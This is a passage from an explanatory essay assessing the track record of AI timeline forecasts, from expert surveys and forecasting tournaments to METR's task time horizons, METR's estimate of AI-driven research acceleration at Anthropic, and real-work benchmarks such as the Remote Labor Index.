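*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) analyses five well-known cases. One is the plan for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, whose organisers hoped for significant progress in a single summer. Another is the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of AI. In 1965 Dreyfus pointed out that chess programs could not even play at amateur level, and in 1967 he lost a game to one. He was largely right about the limits of the methods of his day, but an accurate account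 of current systems' limits may go out of date within two years.

Famous predictions are also a poor sample of what researchers believed. In the early 1970s the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 67 computer scientists, about ten times the number who made well-known public predictions before 1980. Their answers suggest that most did not expect human-level AI even by 2014. The typical researcher of the 1970s was therefore much more cautious than Simon and more accurate.

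### Always twenty years away?

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The predicted arrival was most often 15 to 25 years away. Failed predictions showed much the same pattern as those still open, which is a reason to doubt the open ones. A correct prediction also doesn't show that the forecaster knew the timing, since someone who predicts AI "in 20 years" every year will be right once, 20 years before it arrives.

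Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. People still repeat this finding, but it came from a spreadsheet error. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) identified the mistake, and both researchers accepted the correction. Their database had no column for expertise, and the column they used recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority", meaning unexplained expert opinion. An expert who gave reasons could therefore be counted as a non-expert, and five people, including Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups.

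Armstrong then divided the predictors by occupation and got these results:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working specifically on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

AGI researchers and futurists expected AI sooner than the other groups did, but Armstrong warned that the data were extremely sparse. The differences also don't show that any group was more accurate, since people who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it.

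A related claim is the Maes–Garreau law, named after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. It holds that people predict a technology they hope for will arrive shortly before they expect to die. If so, a 30-year-old who expects to live to 80 should predict AI in about 50 years, and a 60-year-old in about 20. Armstrong and Sotala compared the predictions with the predictors' life expectancies and found no such pattern.

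A weaker version, that people predict success within their own lifetimes, is often true but proves little. Most 40-year-olds can expect to live another 40 years, so a forecast of 15 to 25 years falls within their expected lifetimes whether or not thoughts of death influenced it.

### What AI researchers expect

Surveys avoid some of these problems because the organisers choose whom to ask. Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075.

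Katja Grace, who found the spreadsheet error, has since led the largest series of such surveys for the research group AI Impacts. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods lists four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the first three. The Hungarian news article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) describes the fourth, which AI Impacts published in September 2026. The table shows the year in which the combined answers reach a 50% chance.

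| Round | Respondents | Machines better and cheaper at every task | Every occupation automatable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

In 2016, researchers said AI would be able to do "every task" in 45 years. By 2024, they put the date at 2042, only 18 years ahead. Had they still said 45 years, the date would have been 2069. They clearly changed their minds, mostly between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. But the latest date is close to the one Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave more than a decade earlier. Researchers' expected dates moved later and then earlier again, although the two series used different samples and questions.

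The near-term answers changed far less. For 32 tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the expected date moved earlier by one year on average. Of the 18 tasks from the 2016 round, 15 had later dates in 2023. The 2016 respondents were probably too optimistic about some tasks, but some dates would have moved later even if the 2016 forecast had been right. Grace and colleagues kept tasks on the list even if AI might already have accomplished them, and a respondent in 2023 was unlikely to answer "2021".

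### The gap between two wordings

The gap between the last two date columns is the strangest result in the series. The first of these columns is for "high-level machine intelligence", which Grace and colleagues defined as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second is for "full automation of labour", when machines could do the same for every occupation. Because occupations consist of tasks, full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence, yet respondents put it 56 to 104 years later.

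Both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", yet *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, attributes the later date to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Grace and colleagues don't know the reason for the gap. They point out that respondents to the second question had first estimated automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the jobs that are hardest to automate may well have led them to choose a later date. Only the first question asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

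Another change of wording made a smaller but still large difference. Half of the respondents named the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The others estimated the chance within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023, the first group's answers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 17 years, compared with 34 years for the second group. That 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, which made headlines.

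*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that the dates also depend on how researchers combine the answers. Researchers must fit a probability curve to the three points each person gives, then merge the curves. Suppose one person spreads their probability evenly over 2030–2040, another over 2040–2060 and a third over 2100–2200. The average of their medians is 2078. If we average their probabilities instead, as Grace and colleagues did, the average reaches 50% in 2050.

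The 2024 round also had a response rate of only about 10%, and its organisers think it probably underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, who now publish less. The wording of the questions matters more, because someone citing researchers to support a date for the agentic phase can choose either 2042 or 2098 from the same survey, although both milestones include physical work and neither requires anyone to use the machines.

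### The expert panel in 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a newer project from the Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs forecasting tournaments, comes closer to the working definition. It surveys computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers every month. It also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts in tournaments.

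In April and May 2026 the panel answered a question about AGI, which Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. (A footnote on the same page gives a different definition, which refers to the top human performance.)

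The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The institute's headline gives 2050 as the median forecast, but leaves out the 20% chance that it won't happen this century. Including that, the chance of AGI is about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, reaching 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median of 2047.

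The same experts gave, on average, a 35% chance that AI's effect on society by 2040 would be at least comparable to that of agriculture, which is close to the definition of transformative AI. This is higher than the probability they gave to AGI by 2039. They may think that AI well short of AGI could transform society, or they may have reacted to the wording, like Grace's respondents.

For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts predicted what share of the panel would choose each of three descriptions of AI progress at the end of 2030. Their average answer for "rapid progress" was 23%. The institute first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then changed the wording after critics objected. These are different quantities, because an expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid progress" whatever happened would also answer 23%, even if they thought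 rapid progress had no chance of occurring.

Some of the panel's forecasts already look slow. One question used METR's task time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. At an 80% success rate, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Five-sixths of the increase that the median expert expected over eight months had happened in 18 days.

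In the survey of August and September 2025 described in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the experts gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics that each carry a $1 million prize. One of them, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI in November 2026. A 60% forecast is reasonably good for something that happens, but if the yearly chance were constant, it would imply only about a 7% chance of success within the first 14 months.

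### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 tournament in which the institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, disease and climate change. Participants debated for four months and had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much. The specialists remained more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run.

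Forecasts closed at the end of October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four AI questions:

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
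| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts were closer on all four questions. Multiplied together, the ratios in the four rows imply that the experts gave the full set of outcomes about 65 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. That overstates the experts' advantage because the questions are not independent. Anyone who underestimated language models in general would have done badly on all of them. Some AI questions also had very few expert forecasts. For example, only five domain experts answered one about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say that AGI existed.

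Across all 38 questions, however, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Both groups were also too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected equipment that removes carbon dioxide directly from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups underestimated AI progress in the same tournament, but their forecasts don't show a general tendency to underestimate new technology.

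Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

Accuracy on the 38 questions had close to zero correlation with estimates of each of the long-term risks, so it couldn't be used, as the organisers had hoped, to judge whose views about the long run deserved more trust. This may be partly because, in Karger and colleagues' results, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. Events in 2024 can't settle which of two people is right about 2100 if both made the same forecasts for 2024.

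Superforecasters no longer seem to expect slower AI progress than domain experts do. In 2022, they gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, while the experts gave 9%. In the 2026 panel, superforecasters expected AGI slightly sooner than experts did. They also expected AI to reach an eight-hour task time horizon in 2028, while experts expected 2030. The questions and participants were different in 2022 and 2026.

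### Forecasts for a single year

People who already expect fast progress have done better on technical questions. At the start of 2025, 421 people, most of them fairly junior and with some experience in AI, answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results at the end of the year:

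| Measure | Starting value | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
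| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecast was very close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. The group forecast only about half of the companies' actual revenue, partly because the survey gave an out-of-date starting figure. But many respondents expected revenue to triple at most, and tripling the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion, which was still too low. The group also overestimated public concern by a factor of about three. Forecasters can extend a visible trend in benchmark scores, and Epoch AI suggests that they did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data.

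Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate in their short-run forecasts than those who expected it later, so here too short-run accuracy gave no reason to prefer either side's long-run view. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still doubt that high scores will let companies replace their accountants with AI.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected the developments that company heads predicted for the next six months to take 6 to 18 months instead would have done well. Todd says he also underestimated progress, although critics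 had accused him in March 2025 of repeating the companies' hype.

Some forecasts have still overestimated how fast AI would improve. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of dated public statements, includes a prediction that AI would score 75% on the test Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, one of the best models at the time, scored 37.2%.

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

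In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story that describes AI in each year from 2022 to 2026. It is one of the most celebrated AI forecasts of recent years. Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts are discussed above. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that "he got it all right", but also lists several things he got wrong.

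A more careful assessment, *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025), extracts 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and grades 19 as completely right, 9 as partly right or ambiguous, and 7 as wrong. (The post's total row lists 8 as partly right or ambiguous and 6 as wrong, which doesn't match its figures for each year.) The completely right share fell from 78% for 2022 to 50% for 2023 and 44% for 2024.

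The grader used Arb Research's scale, which gives a correct prediction 2, a near miss 1 and a wrong prediction 0. Kokotajlo's predictions averaged 1.34, while Arb gave Isaac Asimov's an average of 0.82. But Asimov was predicting 36 years ahead on average. The grader also spent only about an hour and relied mostly on intuition.

Some of the correct predictions were hard to make in 2021. Kokotajlo predicted that revenue in 2023 would be enough to cover the cost of training a model within about a year, and his estimate of the computing power used in the largest training run of 2024 was roughly right. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), he says he worked out the obvious next steps for existing technology, from predicting text to chatbots, written reasoning and groups of cooperating agents. He thinks getting the exact years right was partly luck.

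His errors went in both directions. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in 2024, but it did so in 2022. AI became good at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2022, three years sooner than in his story. He expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, but it got worse. His figure of hundreds of millions of people talking to chatbots in 2026 was too low. He now thinks he was probably wrong to predict a flood of AI propaganda that would divide the internet into separate ideological zones.

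He was right that capable agents would appear in 2025 but wrong about how companies would make them. He expected companies to train language models on games, but they mostly used problems in mathematics, programming and web research. A correct date gives less reason to trust a forecaster's next one if the predicted mechanism was wrong.

### Karpathy's decade of agents

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early days, objected to people in the industry calling 2025 the year of agents, and said this would be the decade of agents instead. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he says he uses coding agents every day and finds them extremely impressive. But by an agent he means something like an employee or an intern, and the agents of the time could not fill that role because they lacked intelligence, handled computers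 poorly and could not remember what someone had told them.

Karpathy's sense of "agent" is close to the working definition of an agentic phase. The programmer Willison (2025) had accepted 2025 as the year of agents the day before he heard Karpathy's interview. He noticed that they were using different definitions, so they could agree about everything the software could do and still give dates ten years apart.

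Patel asked why it would take a decade rather than one year or 50. Karpathy answered that the problems seemed solvable but difficult, and that after about 15 years of watching other people's predictions, "it just feels like a decade to me". During those years he worked at OpenAI on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He now thinks that project was far too early, because such agents needed a language model to build on. He also thinks the field's long focus on games, the route Kokotajlo had expected to work, was a mistake.

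His forecast has nine years left to run. Even then it will be hard to score, because he gave no probability and did not say how many employers would have to prefer an agent to a person. It is also based on intuition rather than a model, and a figure as round as ten years may be only a rough guess.

### Which forecasts people remember

Kokotajlo's essay is famous because so much of it came true. If it had failed, few people would have graded it in 2025, and Collier would probably not have interviewed him about it in 2026. Suppose 1,000 people each make ten yes-or-no predictions by tossing a coin. On average, about one of them will get all ten right and another ten will get nine right. If we hear only about those 11, we will greatly overestimate how accurate coin-tossing is.

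Luck alone is unlikely to explain Kokotajlo's success, because his predictions were far more detailed than coin tosses. But to tell how much of it was skill, someone would have to collect all the comparable scenarios from 2021, including the forgotten ones, and grade them by the same rules.

Histories of AI include Simon's predictions because they were bold and wrong, while few people remember the cautious answers to Michie's survey. People can cite Simon to argue that AI forecasters are always too optimistic, or Kokotajlo to argue the opposite. In the interview with Collier, Kokotajlo names Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, as one of the people who were most right. Legg expected in the 2000s that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s, but it had not arrived at the time of the interview.

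The remedy is to choose the forecasters before anyone knows the results, as the tournament and the expert panel did, or to publish every grade. The annual State of AI Report (2026) grades its own predictions for the following year and publishes the misses as well as the hits. Its 59 predictions from 2018 to 2024 produced 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses. Its 10 predictions from 2025 produced 2 hits, 5 partial hits and 3 misses.

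Kokotajlo's later scenario, *AI 2027*, is a fairer test of his judgement than the 2021 essay, because he was already well known when it appeared in April 2025 and people will grade it whether it turns out right or wrong. The AI Futures Project has since changed its forecast dates several times, so graders will have to decide which version counts. Kokotajlo thinks the scenario is an easier forecast than the earlier essay because it covers fewer years, but also a harder one because it fits more technological change into them.

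## What evidence from today's AI systems bears on the date?

Track records give little reason to prefer one long-range AI forecast to another, so people who argue about the date mostly point to what AI systems are doing now. An observation about these systems supports an early date only to the extent that it is more likely if the agentic phase is near than if it is far off, and even an impressive one may fit a late date just as well.

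### The likelihood test

The date counts as near if an agentic phase, under the working definition, begins by the end of 2036, and as far if it begins later or never. An observation's Bayes factor is its probability if the date is near divided by its probability if the date is far. Multiplying the old odds that the date is near by this factor gives the new odds.

Suppose a forecaster gives a near date a 10% chance, or odds of 1:9, and then observes something that was 60% likely if the date is near and 30% likely if it is far. The Bayes factor is 2, so the odds become 2:9, or about 18%. If the observation had been 95% likely given a near date and 90% likely given a far one, the factor would be 1.06 and the probability would rise only to 10.5%, however remarkable the observation was.

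A surprising result supports a near date only if it was more likely with a near date than with a far one. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Kokotajlo had given about a 4% chance to the way benchmark trends sped up in 2026. If the chance was 6% with a near date and 2% with a far one, the Bayes factor in favour of the near date was 3. If it was 4% either way, the factor was 1, and the surprise gave him no reason to change his dates.

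The agentic phase could be far off for two different reasons. Progress could slow down before agents can do most cognitive work (slow capability), or capable agents could exist within a few years while employers, regulators and courts take decades to hand work over to them, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect (slow adoption). Better test scores are evidence against slow capability but hardly any evidence against slow adoption.

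### The task time horizon

The most widely cited measure of AI progress is METR's task time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced. METR assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a few seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour. Making a financial program run 30 times as fast by rewriting parts of it for graphics chips takes eight hours. A task's length is the average (the geometric mean) of the times taken by the people who succeeded.

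Each AI then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its results:

success rate = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the ratio is five, β is about 0.86, and an AI with a 50% horizon of one hour would succeed on 80% of 12-minute tasks and 12% of ten-hour tasks.

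Reliability matters a great deal for an agentic phase. If people have to redo every failed task, an agent with an 80% success rate leaves them with at least a fifth of the work. Cutting that share to a tenth requires a 90% success rate, which the agent in the example would reach only on tasks of less than five minutes.

GPT-2 (2019) had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 (2025) had one of 110 minutes. Across all the models in the study, the horizon doubled about every seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time at four months. The horizon grows 3.3-fold a year if it doubles every seven months, and eightfold if it doubles every four.

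Epoch AI looked for acceleration by fitting several curves to past data and comparing how well each predicted data held back from the fit. Three of its four capability measures, including the time horizon, showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models.

Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* puts the 80% horizon of an early 2026 preview of Anthropic's Mythos at four hours, somewhat above the 3 hours and 6 minutes that METR reported in May. Naam also cites Benjamin Todd's estimate, based on an index of Anthropic's benchmark scores, that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. No task in METR's original suite took people longer than 30 hours, so Todd's estimate is beyond the range METR had measured.

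METR responded to this problem in November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, although METR estimated those times instead of measuring them. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that the models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

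### What a longer horizon means

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, an essay on METR's results, points out that AI struggles with some simple spatial tasks that people do quickly, and that the reverse also happens. A horizon of an hour therefore does not mean that an AI can do half of all the tasks that take people an hour.

Even within software, difficulty for AI rises unevenly with the time a task takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

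The best current models are well past that flat stretch, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. But they warn that difficulty might level off again or climb steeply for tasks somewhere beyond 30 hours, and that the existing data can't show which.

They also found that an AI's repeated attempts at the same task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% that METR's type of model implies. A 50% success rate therefore mostly reflects a mixture of tasks that the AI nearly always completes and tasks that it nearly always fails, so employers can learn which tasks to hand over.

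The human times depend on who does the work. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained METR's own software to fix the same problems. AI performance matched predictions based on the contractors' times. A five-hour task on this scale might therefore take an experienced insider between 17 minutes and an hour.

Real work is also messier than the test. METR scored its tasks on 16 features that make work messy, such as a changing environment. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that the average score was 3.2 and that none scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Models did worse on METR's messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate, which is some evidence that the trend holds for messier work, but weaker evidence for work far messier than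 anything in the suite.

Suppose continued exponential growth in time horizons up to 2026 had an 80% chance if the date is near, 70% if it is far because adoption is slow, and 20% if it is far because capability grows slowly. A forecaster who considers the two routes to a far date equally likely would give that growth a 45% chance under a far date, the average of 70% and 20%. Seeing the growth would then favour a near date by a Bayes factor of about 1.8, enough to raise a 10% chance of a near date to about 17%.

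A second, similar result would be weaker evidence. After the first, slow adoption accounts for 78% of the remaining probability of a far date, because the result was much less likely under slow capability than under slow adoption. The chance of another good result under a far date is now 59%, so the Bayes factor falls to about 1.4. Someone who already expects capable agents and doubts only that employers will use them has little reason to change their date, even if agents pass one benchmark after another.

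### Research speed at AI companies

The earliest forecasts depend heavily on AI speeding up AI research, which would make agents improve faster. The most detailed evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

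The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's progress on this index had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the change.

METR thought that factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025, but it now credits AI with roughly 80% of the acceleration. If the acceleration added 90% to the old pace, AI alone added about 72%, raising the pace about 1.7-fold. Most of AI's contribution came from helping human researchers. Fully autonomous contributions were still minor, though METR saw signs that they would soon matter more.

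The 1.9 depends on how the analysis is done. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from every developer gave 1.4. With 1.4, the same calculation as before would put AI's contribution at about 1.3-fold. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

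In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd had another guess about why Anthropic's index and Epoch AI's differ. He thought Anthropic's probably contains more programming and agentic tasks, while progress in advanced mathematics has more influence on Epoch AI's. He would watch Anthropic's more closely because programming matters more for speeding up AI research.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises other reasons METR acknowledged for why its estimate could be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate could also be too low if agents are now taking over more research tasks and increasing the pace further.

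Other figures from Anthropic are more dramatic but less informative. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees with access to the company's best internal model said in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

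Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The company says in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated that each researcher's output had still at least doubled, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old, though some of his colleagues disagree.

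Outsiders can't check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make the work harder to check, but argued that the missing details are commercially sensitive and would help other companies accelerate.

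We can estimate how much the secrecy weakens the evidence. Suppose a real doubling of Anthropic's speed had a 60% chance if the date is near and 20% if it is far, which gives a Bayes factor of 3. Outsiders see only METR's conclusion. Suppose METR would report a doubling 80% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it were not. The chance of such a report is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% if the date is near, and 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% if it is far, so the Bayes factor falls from 3 to 1.75.

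In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that July's models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration.

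Forecasters had reason to react differently to the study because they had expected different results. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected much acceleration and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz had already assumed close to a doubling and changed his views only slightly. That is reasonable if he had already counted the same progress based on the companies' own statements.

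Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

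Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, gave a quite different account a few weeks later. In an interview that The News International covered in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026), he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains. Both accounts could be true if most of the effect came with the newest models. If not, the October report deserves more weight, because it rests on a measured trend, while an interview is also a chance to promote new products.

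According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, although their analysis leaves open how much AI contributed. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute, but a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. METR's 80% is therefore far less certain than the finding that Anthropic accelerated.

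### Tests on real work

Freelance projects are closer to the working definition than programming exercises. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 of them in fields such as architecture, video production, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

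The best AI managed this on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* gave a rate of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On the 230 projects that Mazeika and colleagues keep private for scoring, that means the best result rose from about 6 successes to 95 in 13 months.

This does not mean that agents could take over 41% of freelance work. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve talking to people, physical work or results that take time to judge, such as a website's higher search ranking. The index covers 23 of the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a site for hiring freelancers. A client who gave all 230 projects to Fable 5.2 would also have to find the 135 that were not good enough. Under the working definition, people could spend at most 69 minutes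 on instructions, checks and corrections for the median project.

The increase is still some of the better evidence for a near date. The projects come from real jobs and many have no simple right answer, so a company can't easily get a high score by training its models on problems that a computer can grade. If AI could improve only at programming and mathematics, the index would probably not have risen so far. However, the increase would be almost as likely if adoption were slow as if the date were near, because the index measures what agents can do when someone gives them the work.

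Epoch AI ran a smaller but more demanding test on tasks from its own work, described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). None of the six recent models it tested met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre.

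The models' weaknesses were much like those in METR's judgement tasks. They reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings, and preferred their own output to better human work. Such faults make an agent hard to leave unsupervised even when most of its work is good. But the test covers only one small organisation, and an ability that averages 82% against an employee's standard does not look decades away.

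### Reliable tasks inside the laboratories

Naam argues that agents can't reliably do long tasks even inside the companies that make them, where they should be most likely to succeed. Using data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own research, he finds that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates from benchmarks are about six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times as long.

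Part of this gap arises because the benchmark measures tasks by how long they take outside contractors. If contractors take 5 to 18 times as long as insiders, a benchmark task of six to nine hours would take an insider between 20 minutes and nearly two hours. The remaining gap is still large, at two- to eightfold, and the messiness of real work is a plausible explanation.

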